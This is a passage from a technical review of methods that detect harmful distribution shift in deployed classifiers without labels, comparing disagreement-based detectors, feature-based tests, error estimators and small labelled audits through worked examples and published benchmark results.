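A short calculation makes the idea more precise. Let a be the gradient of the anchor loss, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let e be the gradient of the disagreement loss. A training step of size s moves the decoder by −s(a + e), which changes the anchor loss by approximately

−s · |a|² − s · (a · e)

The first term is the improvement the anchors would produce alone. The second depends on the inner product a · e. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, a · e is negative and the second term cancels part of the improvement.

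When training changes only the decoder's last layer, a · e is an average over all pairs of one anchor and one batch input. Each pair contributes a product of two numbers. The first is how similar their features are. The second is positive if the two losses push towards the same label and negative if they push towards different ones. With two labels and a batch from P, the typical cases are:

- The anchor and the batch input have the same label. Their features are similar, so the first number is positive. The anchor loss pushes towards that label and the disagreement loss pushes away from it, so the second is negative.
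- They have different labels. Their features point in opposite directions, so the first number is negative. Both losses now push towards the anchor's label, so the second is positive.

The product is negative either way, so the gradients conflict. If the features of a shifted batch are at right angles to those of the anchors, the first number is close to zero and the conflict disappears.

The separation theorem states how far apart the two anchor losses must be. After T steps, the expected loss with a source batch exceeds the expected loss with a shifted batch by at least

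T · s · (γ − εB) − a term of the order of T²s²

where γ measures the strength of the conflict on source batches, ε is the largest cosine between the features of an anchor and those of a shifted input, and B is a constant that depends on the size of the features. The theorem is useful only if ε is below γ/B, so that the features are nearly at right angles. Nguyen and colleagues estimated these quantities for ten benchmarks, and the condition failed on all ten. It also doesn't mention the predictor's errors on Q, so even where it held, it would not separate harmful shifts from benign ones.

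They then measured the conflict between gradients directly, which is a sensible test of the explanation when the worst-case theorem doesn't apply. On nine of the ten datasets, the gradients conflicted more for source batches than for shifted ones. The difference was weakest or reversed on CIFAR-10 and the heart disease records, where the anchor losses also hardly differed. They followed training step by step on six datasets. In all six, the anchor loss with shifted batches fell faster when the gradients were better aligned. With source batches, this held in four. In the other two, the gradients conflicted almost as strongly as possible throughout, so their alignment varied too little to show a correlation.

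A separate guarantee limits false alarms. If the operator fixes the settings in advance, CALD with 50 rehearsals and a target of 5 per cent raises the alarm on an unshifted batch at most 3 times in 51, or about 5.9 per cent of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover the main experiment, because Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to help choose the learning rate for each dataset. They report that a fixed learning rate gives similar power on average, with false alarms close to the limit.

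#### Results on harmful and benign shifts

The tests of CALD used 14 datasets and batches of 128 inputs. Seven of the datasets are ordinary tables, and the other seven are images or text that pretrained models had converted into numbers. The shifts include benign ones, which makes this a harder and more useful test than the Detectron's. A shift counted as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, a cutoff that reflects how precisely 1,280 inputs can measure the drop.

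The table gives the share of batches that caused an alarm. A good detector should have values near 0 in the first seven rows and near 1 in the rest. Of the 15 rivals, the table includes a simple test of the model's confidence in its answers and GradOrth, which uses the model's gradients.

| Dataset | Points of accuracy lost | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | Confidence | GradOrth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
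| Adult Income | −9.4 (a gain) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Diabetes Readmission | −2.3 (a gain) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Amazon Reviews | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Credit Default | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Folktables | 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Bank Marketing | 4.4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CelebA | 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| CivilComments | 7.4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
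| Camelyon17 | 8.9 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Waterbirds | 11.6 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Heart disease | 15.6 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| PACS | 27.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Covertype | 83.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With TabICL, CALD detects six of the seven harmful shifts almost every time. On the seventh, the heart disease data, it flags 71 per cent of batches of 128 patients. The Detectron's disagreement version flagged 82 per cent of batches of only 50, though with a different predictor. CALD does much worse on the benign shifts. It nearly always flags Diabetes Readmission, where accuracy went up.

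Some of the other alarms counted as false may have detected real losses of accuracy. On Bank Marketing, accuracy fell 4.4 points, just under the cutoff. If both accuracy figures come from 1,280 inputs, that drop is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real, and an operator might well want to know about it.

The results in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison don't quite support their claim that CALD is the only detector that does well on most harmful shifts and also doesn't flag most benign ones. GradOrth flags at least 95 per cent of batches on four of the seven harmful shifts, and at most 23 per cent on four of the seven benign ones. CALD with TabICL is better than GradOrth on the harmful shifts and about as good on the benign ones, but CALD with TabPFN is no better on the harmful shifts and worse on the benign ones, averaged over datasets.

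The simple confidence test is even harder to beat. On the harmful shifts, it and CALD with TabICL both have an average alarm rate of 0.95. On the benign shifts, the averages are 0.55 for confidence and 0.43 for CALD, but the whole difference comes from the Adult Income dataset, without which they are 0.48 and 0.50. The 15 methods compared with CALD include no domain classifiers or other disagreement detectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether CALD improves on those.

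#### Why CALD can't track harm exactly

Two controlled experiments were more favourable to CALD. In the first, Nguyen and colleagues used artificial two-dimensional data and either rotated the boundary between the classes, which lowered accuracy, or slid the inputs along the boundary, which didn't. In the second, they varied the share of unusual photographs in Waterbirds, where most pictures show water birds on water and land birds on land. As the loss of accuracy grew, CALD's ability to distinguish shifted from unshifted batches rose from chance to perfect. It responded little to a benign slide of 0.7 standard deviations, but it did respond to slides of 2.1 and 7.1.

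They conclude that no feature-based monitor can be perfectly calibrated to harm. Accuracy changes only when probability moves into or out of E, the region where the predictor is wrong, but the anchor loss depends on the whole batch. A shift among inputs that the predictor gets right can therefore change the anchor loss without changing accuracy.

They suggest adding a second signal that estimates how much more common the region where f makes mistakes has become. This could help when the source data already contain examples of those mistakes, but not in Example A, where f makes no mistakes on P.

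### How restricted the tested classes were

The benchmarks for the Detectron and D3M don't deliberately use a model class that is too simple. They use deep networks for the photographs and tissue images, and with enough training such a network can disagree with the predictor on almost any batch. The Detectron's boosted trees for heart disease are also flexible. They combine ten trees, each with up to six splits on a path, whereas Example C needed only three.

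Classes like these almost certainly contain a critic that disagrees with the predictor on Q, and the high power on Camelyon17 is good evidence that training can find one from very few inputs. That result has no bearing on a bank's linear score or a hospital's short checklist, because those model classes may not contain such a critic.

CALD comes closer to using a restricted model class because the PFN's features stay fixed, so no decoder can distinguish inputs with identical features. If a shift leaves the distribution of features unchanged, the distribution of the anchor loss is also unchanged, and CALD flags the shift no more often than it raises false alarms, however harmful the shift is.

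The size of the decoder may matter as well. CALD flagged only 19 per cent of the Camelyon17 batches and 46 per cent of the Waterbirds batches with TabPFN, but at least 99 per cent of each with TabICL, whose decoder is roughly ten times as large. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that TabPFN's decoder is too small to separate the two aims when a shift affects only some groups of inputs.

That would be an example of a restricted class hiding a harmful shift, but the evidence is weak. TabPFN and TabICL differ in their training and features as well as their decoders, and on Folktables the smaller decoder gave far fewer false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues also found that training only the last layer works about as well as training the whole decoder, which suggests that the number of trainable parts isn't the main limit. Comparing decoders of several sizes on the same features would be a fairer test.

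## Experiments that change the detector's class or its features

Rosenfeld and Garg ran roughly this kind of experiment in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. They kept each predictor fixed, varied how much of its internal information the critic could use, and checked whether their upper bound on the predictor's error still held.

### Critics on features, logits and fewer components

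The layers of a deep network before the last one turn an input into a list of numbers called features. The last layer turns the features into one raw score per label, called a logit. The logits are linear functions of the features, so every linear critic on the logits is also a linear critic on the features, which makes the feature critics the richer class. A ResNet-18, one of the networks in the experiment, has 512 features but only ten logits when there are ten labels.

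The experiment covered 11 image datasets, including CIFAR-10, Camelyon17 and satellite photographs, and five ways of training the predictor. Two, DANN and CDAN, are domain-adversarial methods, which learn features that make P and Q hard to tell apart. The other three are labelled "ordinary" in the table below. Rosenfeld and Garg calculated each limit with a 1 per cent risk of error and used the hidden labels to check it. The gap is the average difference between the limit and the true error rate, in percentage points.

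| Critic | Ordinary: limit held | Ordinary: gap | Domain-adversarial: limit held | Domain-adversarial: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| On the logits | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| On the logits, no sampling margin | 75.6% | 8.3 | 41.7% | 6.4 |

With ordinary training, the richer class gained almost nothing. The 98.9 per cent figure is consistent with one failure in 90 cases, about what a 1 per cent risk allows, and in that case the limit was only 0.1 points below the true error rate. The feature critics nearly doubled the gap between the limit and the true error rate. If the true error rate were 20 per cent, a typical limit from a feature critic would be 48 per cent, which would worry an operator even though the predictor was doing fairly well.

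Even so, both kinds of critic were much safer than the alternatives. Four methods that estimate the error rate from the predictor's confidence had average gaps of only 7 to 11 points on the ordinary predictors, but they underestimated the error rate for 70 to 88 per cent of the shifts.

Rosenfeld and Garg then restricted the critics further by keeping only the top principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. At the extreme they kept one direction in 128, or four in a network with 512 features. The limits fell as the class shrank, eventually dropping below the true error rate for a large share of the shifts. This is the most direct evidence that restricting the class can make a detector miss harm on real images, because the predictor, the data and the loss stayed the same. The number of dimensions isn't all that matters. Ten logits were usually enough, probably because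 they had already been trained to separate the labels, whereas principal components only reflect how much the features vary.

#### A warning sign that needs no labels

Critics with too few components were also harder to train. With the full features, a critic quickly learned to agree with the predictor on P. With very few, its agreement rose slowly and unevenly. Rosenfeld and Garg turned this into a score:

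score = a_m / (a_1 + |a_2 − a_1| + … + |a_m − a_(m−1)|)

Here a_i is the share of source inputs on which the critic agrees with the predictor after the i-th pass through the data, and m is the pass with the highest agreement. If agreement never falls before pass m, the score is 1. If it goes from 60 to 80 to 70 to 90 per cent, the score is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. Results with low scores tended to have limits that were too low, and discarding them gave tighter limits with few serious failures.

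This is useful because an operator otherwise has no sign that the class has become too small. But the score penalises only reversals, so a critic that improves slowly and steadily still gets a 1. A low score is also ambiguous, because if P and Q are the same, a critic that has to agree on one and disagree on the other will probably score low even in a rich class.

### Features that hide the shift

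When the limit includes the sampling margin, nearly all the failures come from domain-adversarial predictors. Rosenfeld and Garg expected this because domain-adversarial training restricts the discrepancy that any critic on the features can reach.

Example B shows how such training can remove the critic that a detector needs. Each of x1 and x2 predicts the label perfectly on P, and the shift is detectable only from the two together. A domain-adversarial method therefore does best by keeping one and discarding the other, but the available data don't show which one to keep. If it keeps x2, the predictor is wrong on all of Q, and the critic that would have detected this is no longer available because it used x1.

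The experiment suggests that real domain-adversarial training is less thorough. Critics on the full features never failed, even for these predictors, so the features must still have contained traces of the shift, but the logits retained too few of them. When the limits did fail, they were 5.3 points too low on average, a smaller error than that of the confidence-based estimates.

The training loss also caused some of the failures. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant and colleagues repeated the experiment with critics on the logits. On domain-adversarial predictors, the limit failed 13 times with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss and 6 times with a different loss and the same class of critics. So in about half of these cases, the class contained a good enough critic that training hadn't found.

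### A better search in the same class

The new disagreement loss is −ln(1 − s), where s is the probability that the critic assigns to the predictor's label. It penalizes only a high s, while the Detectron's loss also penalizes an uneven split of the remaining probability among the other labels.

Let p and q again be the densities of P and Q at one input. The critic's expected loss there is

−p · ln(s) − q · ln(1 − s)

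which is lowest when s = p/(p + q). So s drops below one half exactly when q exceeds p, which is where a critic should contradict the predictor. With two labels this settles the matter.

With more than two labels, it doesn't. If s is 0.4 and nine other labels share the remaining 0.6 evenly, the predictor's label is still the most probable, so the critic still agrees. The loss is the same however the critic divides the 0.6. Marchant and colleagues offer a proof that minimising their loss always leads to the best critic when the search covers all functions, but one step assumes that the most probable label must have a probability above one half. This holds only for two labels, so the guarantee mentioned earlier fails for more. With ten labels, in the worst case, the critic contradicts the predictor only where q exceeds 9p, as with the Detectron's loss.

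The new loss still has a practical advantage because each training step raises the scores of the other labels in proportion to their current probabilities. The most probable of them therefore gains the most and tends to overtake the predictor's label. The Detectron's loss pushes the other labels towards equal probabilities, which makes it hardest for any one of them to overtake the predictor's label.

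The results fit this explanation. In almost 80 per cent of 130 combinations of shift and predictor, the new loss found a discrepancy at least as large as the one Rosenfeld and Garg's loss found. Marchant and colleagues also tested the new loss in the Detectron on the heart disease records. The two losses are identical when there are only two labels, so the team used the records' original five, which run from no disease to severe disease. The table gives the AUC, here the chance that a shifted batch looks more suspicious than an unshifted one.

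| Patients in the batch | Detectron's loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The critics were boosted trees in both columns, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap in any row. With ten patients, the better search removed about half of the remaining error without changing the model class.

#### Limits of 100 per cent

Finding more disagreement has a drawback when the aim is an upper limit on error. Marchant and colleagues report the limits for 17 shifts with ordinary predictors and critics on the logits. The Detectron's loss gave a limit below the true error rate for five of them. For pixelated CIFAR-10 images, for instance, the limit was 28.1 per cent and the true rate was 32.0 per cent. The new loss gave one limit that was too low, and Rosenfeld and Garg's loss gave none. Each figure comes from a single run, so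 the difference between one failure and none means little, but five failures in 17 is far above the 1 per cent rate at which the method should fail.

However, the new loss gave a limit of 100 per cent, which is correct but useless, for seven of the 17 shifts, where the true error rates ranged from 25 to 62 per cent. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss did so for three. So even linear critics on the logits can disagree with a predictor almost everywhere on Q if trained hard enough to do so.

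They can also miss deliberate harm. Rosenfeld and Garg's argument for their method assumes that nobody chose the true labels to contradict the predictor. Marchant and colleagues altered images very slightly so that the predictor misclassified them but the critic still agreed with it. On a dataset with 13 broad object categories, attacking half of the images raised the error rate from 46.5 to 69.7 per cent, but the limit on the error rate from the new loss rose only from 44.2 to 47.0 per cent.

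### Critics that can contradict anything

Too much flexibility has a different effect on a detector that raises alarms. Ginsberg and colleagues recorded it while training the Detectron's critics. They gave the critics 100 images at a time, from either CIFAR-10 or the shifted CIFAR-10.1, and measured the disagreement rate after each small batch of training data.

At first, disagreement rose much faster on the shifted images, and ten training batches were enough for the test to distinguish the two sets almost perfectly. The difference between the disagreement rates was largest after about 50 batches, then shrank until the critics disagreed with the predictor on nearly every image in both sets.

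If critics contradict source inputs too often, the test cannot raise an alarm. Suppose they contradict each input independently with probability r, and an alarm requires more disagreements than 95 per cent of rehearsals produce. In a batch of 50, an alarm takes at least 32 disagreements when r is 50 per cent, and at least 49 when r is 90 per cent. Once r exceeds about 94 per cent, no alarm is possible, because more than 5 per cent of rehearsals reach the maximum of 50. For a batch of ten, the limit is about 74 per cent.

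This is why the earlier advice was to stop when critics disagree with the predictor on about half of ordinary inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues offer this as a rough guide, since the best stopping point depends on the data and the learning algorithm. Even then, a batch of ten raises an alarm only if critics disagree with the predictor on at least nine inputs.

The other safeguard, which stops training when accuracy on held-out source data drops by more than 5 per cent, is more selective. If the batch comes from P, no pattern separates it from other source inputs, so a critic can disagree with the predictor on the batch only by learning arbitrary exceptions. This tends to damage its predictions on similar inputs, and the drop in accuracy ends training. If the batch comes from a different region, the critic can learn a rule that applies only there and keep its source accuracy, so training continues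 and disagreement keeps growing.

The Detectron's image critics also start from the predictor's own weights and train on CIFAR-10 for at most ten epochs. The network could represent almost any labelling of a small batch, but the critics come from a much smaller class, roughly the networks that short training can reach from the predictor. Nobody can define this class explicitly, the way we could define "intervals at least 2 units long", or check whether it includes a critic that exposes a particular failure.

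Ginsberg and colleagues say that an operator may tune the training on either the source data or the new batch, as long as they then use the same settings for both. Tuning on source data is safer, because an operator who picks the training length that gives the most disagreement on the new batch, without repeating that choice in every rehearsal, will raise more false alarms than intended.

In Example A, the interval rules flagged benign shifts. The early-stopping results don't show whether flexible critics do too, because the training curves compare unshifted images only with images under a harmful shift.

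### Detectors that read the predictor's outputs

Some detectors compare the predictor's own outputs or features on old and new inputs instead of training critics. Black box shift detection compares the outputs, either by counting predicted labels or by testing whether the distribution of each label's predicted probability has changed. Mahalanobis detectors measure how far an input's features lie from the average features of the nearest category, relative to the features' usual spread.

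Comparing outputs works very well for the problem that inspired it, a change in how common each label is. Suppose that the inputs within each category look the same as before. Then the chance C(i, j) that the predictor answers i when the true label is j stays fixed, and

Q(f = i) = Σ C(i, j) · Q(g = j), summed over every label j

If the matrix of values C(i, j) is invertible, every change in the mix of true labels also changes the mix of predictions. But covariate shift can change C. In Example B, the predictor goes from always right to always wrong but still answers 1 half the time. Black box shift detection would therefore miss this shift, although a disagreement detector catches it easily.

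Rabanser and colleagues found that comparing the classifier's output probabilities worked best overall on simulated shifts in digits and photographs, including noise, rotations and missing categories. They acknowledge that inputs can change while the outputs keep the same distribution, but guess that this is extremely unlikely unless someone causes it deliberately.

These methods detect shifts less reliably in small batches. In the Detectron's benchmark, with 50 images from the new hospital in Camelyon17, black box shift detection had a power of 0.87 and a Mahalanobis detector had 0.89. With ten images, both had 0.16, compared with 0.97 for the Detectron. With 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, the first two methods had 0.12 and 0.04, about what false alarms alone would produce, although the predictor had lost ten points of accuracy. The CIFAR-10.1 result may just reflect weak tests on small samples,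 so it doesn't establish that the outputs or features had the same distribution.

#### Why identical features mean no power

Let φ(x) be the features of input x. If φ(x) has the same distribution before and after the shift, a detector that uses new inputs only through φ cannot detect the shift, however large the batch.

If φ(x) has the same distribution under Q as under P, the features the detector receives have the same distribution whether the batch comes from Q or P. The chance of an alarm is then the same for both batches, so power equals the false alarm rate, as it does when only the labelling rule changes.

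The proof allows any class of functions on top of the features, so it also covers a domain classifier or an unrestricted critic that receives φ(x) instead of x. It covers detectors that use logits or probabilities too, since these are functions of the features.

The predictor's accuracy can still fall, even under covariate shift. Let e(z) be the chance that the predictor is wrong about an input whose features are z. The error rate is the average of e(z) over the distribution of the features. That distribution hasn't changed, but e(z) can change because inputs with different labels may share the same features, and the mix of those inputs may differ on Q.

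Suppose a network detects pneumonia in chest scans using only one feature, whether the lung contains an opaque patch. It predicts pneumonia whenever there is one. Old scars also cause opaque patches, but someone looking at the whole scan could tell scars from pneumonia.

| Scan | Prediction | Share of P | Share of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from pneumonia | Pneumonia | 18% | 10% |
| Patch from an old scar | Pneumonia | 2% | 10% |
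| No patch | Healthy | 80% | 80% |

If all scans without a patch are healthy, the error rate rises from 2 to 10 per cent, while the share of scans with a patch stays at 20 per cent. Each scan's correct label stays the same, but a patch means pneumonia 90 per cent of the time on P and only 50 per cent on Q. This detector takes only the features as input, so for it the shift is equivalent to a change in the labelling rule, which no monitor can detect without labels.

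A detector can have little power even when the two feature distributions don't match exactly. If the total variation distance between them is t, the detector's power on a batch of m inputs exceeds its false alarm rate by at most m·t. With t = 0.001 and a batch of 50 scans, the difference is at most 5 percentage points, however many of the predictions are wrong.

### How often features hide a new category

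Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this problem is common, using evidence from detectors that judge one input at a time. The researchers mostly study inputs from categories absent from the predictor's training data. Every prediction on such an input is wrong because the correct label isn't among the options.

In one experiment, a network was trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on images of dogs. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. A Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.537 at telling dogs from the three training classes, where 0.5 is chance.

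A detector that tests whole batches might do better than this suggests. If every new image were a dog, the predictor would probably output "cat" far more often than before, and counting its outputs would reveal the shift. But if dogs replaced the cats one for one, the mix of outputs and the features would hardly change.

To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even this classifier made errors on images chosen to resemble ImageNet, the predictors' training set. Its error (one minus the AUC) fell only slowly as the networks grew, and was still above 5 per cent for the largest, which was pretrained on images from across the internet.

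They describe this error as irreducible for every method based on the features. That claim is too strong, because the classifier was linear. A more flexible classifier might have separated features that no linear rule can, just as a tree with two questions separates P from Q in Example C when a single threshold can't. The experiment is good evidence that the features make the difference hard to find, but it doesn't prove that the features no longer contain it.

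Real detectors did even worse, because they don't identify which features matter. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC rose by more than ten percentage points on average when it used only the principal components that worked best for a particular set of unfamiliar images. But components chosen for one set often lowered its AUC on the others, so an operator would need to know the shift before choosing them.

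#### Confidence and its repairs

Detectors based on confidence share these problems. They can also fail because a predictor can have low confidence on a familiar image, such as a photograph that contains two objects, and high confidence on an unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images.

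Their language example is less convincing. A model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 90 per cent of examples from two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have classified many of its examples correctly, in which case a monitor for harmful shift should not raise an alarm.

Bayesian methods, which sample many plausible models, don't necessarily fix this. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer to fixed features and found that its detection got worse with more source data. The extra data reduced uncertainty about the weights, so the sampled models made nearly identical predictions on new inputs as well as old ones. This can happen even when the class is inadequate, because more source data only reduces doubt about which model in the class is best. D3M also uses a Bayesian last layer,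 so it may become less sensitive in the same way.

Another repair, outlier exposure, trains the predictor to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images. It improved detection on most of the tests with new categories, but lowered accuracy by more than 10 per cent on images with covariate shift, such as noisy ones. So large a loss is a good reason to use separate networks for prediction and monitoring.

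### Features learned without labels

A detector could instead use features from a network trained without labels, which wouldn't discard information for the same reasons as the predictor. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that such features can fail too, and call the problem label blindness.

Networks that learn without labels are trained on a substitute task, such as recognising that two altered copies came from the same photograph. Suppose that each input consists of two independent parts, u and v, and that the substitute task depends only on u while the label depends only on v. If training keeps exactly the information the substitute task needs, the features contain no information about v. Selecting the training inputs by label doesn't change this, since v is independent of u. If a shift changes only v, the features have the same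 distribution on P and Q, and the earlier proof applies.

Real networks don't compress this perfectly, and the parts of a real image are rarely independent. Yang and colleagues therefore use Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, for cases where the features contain a little information. Suppose that half of the inputs come from new categories and a detector must say which. If the features carry I bits of information about the answer, its error rate e must satisfy

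−e · log₂(e) − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I

With no information, e is 50 per cent. With 0.1 bits, e is at least 32 per cent, and with 0.5 bits, at least 11 per cent. These bounds hold for any detector that uses those features, however flexible.

Photographs of faces illustrate the problem when the aim is to detect unfamiliar expressions. A network trained without labels didn't respond strongly to the eyebrows or mouth, presumably because it could match two copies of a photograph using other parts of the image.

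Standard benchmarks can hide this weakness because their unfamiliar images often come from a different dataset and differ in many ways unrelated to the label. Yang and colleagues propose a harder test that randomly splits the categories of a single dataset into familiar and unfamiliar ones. Existing methods that use no labels did badly on it. An operator can run a similar test before deployment, without labels from Q, by withholding one category from the source data and checking whether the detector flags it when it is added back.

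## Experiments with tests separate from the predictor's class

When a disagreement detector misses harm, one can either enrich its class of critics or add a test that doesn't search the predictor's class. Such a test doesn't need the true rule g to be in H, but it always has some other requirement, which the three constructed examples help to illustrate.

### A domain classifier beside the disagreement detector

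The simplest arrangement runs a domain classifier and a disagreement detector on the same batch and raises the alarm if either one does. To keep the overall false alarm rate at or below 5 per cent, the operator can allow each test 2.5 per cent. Even if the tests share data, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm can't exceed the sum of their individual false alarm rates.

The split makes both tests only slightly stricter. The domain classifier must get 33 out of 50 held-out inputs right instead of 32, or 532 out of 1,000 instead of 527. The disagreement rate must exceed the rates in 97.5 per cent of the rehearsals instead of 95, and estimating this higher threshold well takes more rehearsals.

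In the table, the critics come from the class used in each example, the domain classifier is a decision tree of depth 2, and training finds the best tree.

| Case | Accuracy lost | Critics (class) | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 points | Silent (thresholds) | Alarm |
| A with the benign Q | None | Silent (thresholds) | Alarm |
| B | 100 points | Alarm (thresholds on one feature) | Alarm |
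| C | 100 points | Silent (trees of depth 2) | Alarm |

The pair detects all three harmful shifts, but so does the domain classifier alone. The disagreement detector is more useful with small batches, such as the 50 photographs from CIFAR-10.1 on which the Detectron did far better.

The pair of tests also flags the benign Q. An operator could avoid this by requiring both tests to raise the alarm, but would then miss the shifts in A and C. Discounting disagreement where P and Q overlap, as Mishra and Liu do, doesn't help either, because P and Q don't overlap in any of the three examples and discounting doesn't add a missing critic to H.

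Contrary to the earlier account of CALD's benchmark, one of the 15 methods compared with CALD is a domain classifier. It is listed as H-divergence and is a logistic regression trained to tell source features from deployment features. Nguyen and colleagues found that it flagged an average of 89 per cent of batches across the seven harmful shifts and 91 per cent across the seven benign ones. A pair that includes this classifier would therefore be of very little help to an operator deciding which alarms to act on.

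A domain classifier therefore replaces the assumption about g with the assumption that the shift lets its own class distinguish P from Q. This assumption can also fail, as in the version of Example C with a third switch, where trees of depth 2 do no better than chance.

### Predicting where the predictor fails

The strength of a shift signal is a poor indicator of harm. For TabPFN on two of the CALD datasets, the average anchor loss differed between source and shifted batches by 0.352 on Diabetes Readmission, where accuracy rose, but by only 0.069 on Camelyon17, where accuracy fell by almost nine points.

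An error estimator is one way to supply the second signal that Nguyen and colleagues recommend, which tracks the predictor's mistakes. Salim Amoukou and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan built a monitor around one in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. It works as follows:

1. Set aside labelled source data that f did not train on, and record f's error on each input.
2. Train a second model on half of these data to predict the error from the input.
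3. On the other half, choose one cutoff for the true error and one for the estimated error. An input counts as high-error if its true error is above the first cutoff, and the monitor flags it if its estimated error is above the second.
4. Choose the pair of cutoffs that flags the largest share of high-error inputs while keeping mistaken flags below 20 per cent of all flags.
5. In deployment, track the share of inputs flagged so far, and raise the alarm when it is clearly too high.

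The cutoffs matter because the estimator usually predicts the size of an error poorly. On four public datasets, it explained less than 30 per cent of the variation in errors. But it only has to rank most high-error inputs above most low-error ones, and after calibration it flagged 40 to 90 per cent of the high-error inputs.

The operator may look at the result after every new input, so an ordinary margin of error is not enough. The monitor uses a confidence sequence, a margin wide enough to hold at all times at once with a chosen probability. The more sensitive of its two tests raises the alarm when

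F − a > b + margins + tolerance

where F is the share of new inputs flagged so far, a is the share of source inputs flagged by mistake, and b is the share flagged correctly. Since a + b is the share of all source inputs that the monitor flags, this test amounts to asking whether flags have become more common. The stricter test replaces b with the share of all high-error source inputs, including those that the estimator misses. It raises fewer false alarms, but it detected none of the shifts in a dataset of California house prices.

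#### The assumption about mistaken flags

The theorem limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, provided that the share of inputs flagged by mistake is no larger in the new data than in the source data. Amoukou and colleagues checked this condition using the hidden labels. It held in about half of their experiments, and in the rest the share in the new data was often less than one percentage point higher.

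The condition can fail even when the estimator's flags are as accurate as before. If a shift doubles the share of flagged inputs and the estimator is right about the same fraction of them, mistaken flags double too. This breaks the condition, even though f does make more of the errors that the estimator can recognise. A violation is more worrying when the new flags are mostly wrong.

#### Results

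Amoukou and colleagues created over 7,000 artificial shifts by removing part of the data before training f and restoring it during deployment. They compared their monitor with a simpler one that tracks the average estimated error. For each method, they counted a shift as harmful if the method would have raised an alarm using the true errors. Their monitor detected 83 per cent of the harmful shifts, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. The simpler monitor detected 67 per cent, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false.

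The test on census data was harder. A model for each US state was trained on data from 2014 to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied to other states and later years. Only 1.9 per cent of the monitor's alarms were false, but it detected only 48 per cent of the harmful shifts. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

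They also compared the monitor with the Detectron on health survey data, using one batch at a time.

| Inputs in the batch | Detectron: harmful shifts detected | Detectron: share of alarms false | Error estimator: harmful shifts detected | Error estimator: share of alarms false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 96% | 61% | 40% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 60% | 63% | 2% |
| 8,593 | 98% | 60% | 74% | 4% |

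They conclude that disagreement detectors tend to raise false alarms over benign shifts. Interval critics do so in Example A, but the table is weaker evidence of a general tendency. The first 1,300 inputs in each run contained no shift, yet the Detectron raised the alarm on 1,126 of 1,700 batches of 100 such inputs. Its rehearsals should keep that rate near 5 per cent, so the rehearsal data probably differed from the supposedly unshifted data, or the calibration went wrong in some other way. The same problem may also have inflated the 60 per cent figure.

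#### What a predictor with no errors teaches

In Example A, f makes no errors on P, so the estimator's training targets are all zero and it learns to predict zero everywhere. It will never flag anything, no matter how rich its class is or how much source data it has. The same is true in Examples B and C.

Suppose, as in an earlier variation, that 2 per cent of source inputs lie between 2 and 3, where f is wrong, and the rest lie between −1 and 1. The estimator can now learn that large inputs are bad, but it has no data between 1 and 2. A decision tree would usually split this gap in the middle, at 1.5. It would then flag 75 per cent of inputs from the harmful Q, where an alarm is justified, and 50 per cent of inputs from the benign Q, where f is always right.

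An error estimator works best when the inputs f tends to get wrong can already be identified in P and become more common in Q, as in the earlier example where f's cutoff was too high. In that example, a single test on about 250 unlabelled inputs would detect the rise in errors 80 per cent of the time, while the idealised D3M missed it. So this method relies on f's future mistakes resembling its past ones instead of on the assumption about H.

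### Ten labels from the deployment distribution

Suppose that an operator can get correct labels for ten inputs drawn at random from Q, and raises the alarm if f is wrong on three or more. In Example A, f is wrong on half of Q, so the number of errors is distributed like the number of heads in ten fair coin tosses. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences, 1 has no heads, 10 have one and 45 have two. The power is therefore

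1 − (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024 = 94.5 per cent

If f's normal error rate were 5 per cent, the false alarm rate would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 · 0.05 · 0.95⁹ − 45 · 0.05² · 0.95⁸ = 1.2 per cent

The test always raises the alarm in Examples B and C, where f is wrong on every new input, and never raises it on the benign Q, where f is always right.

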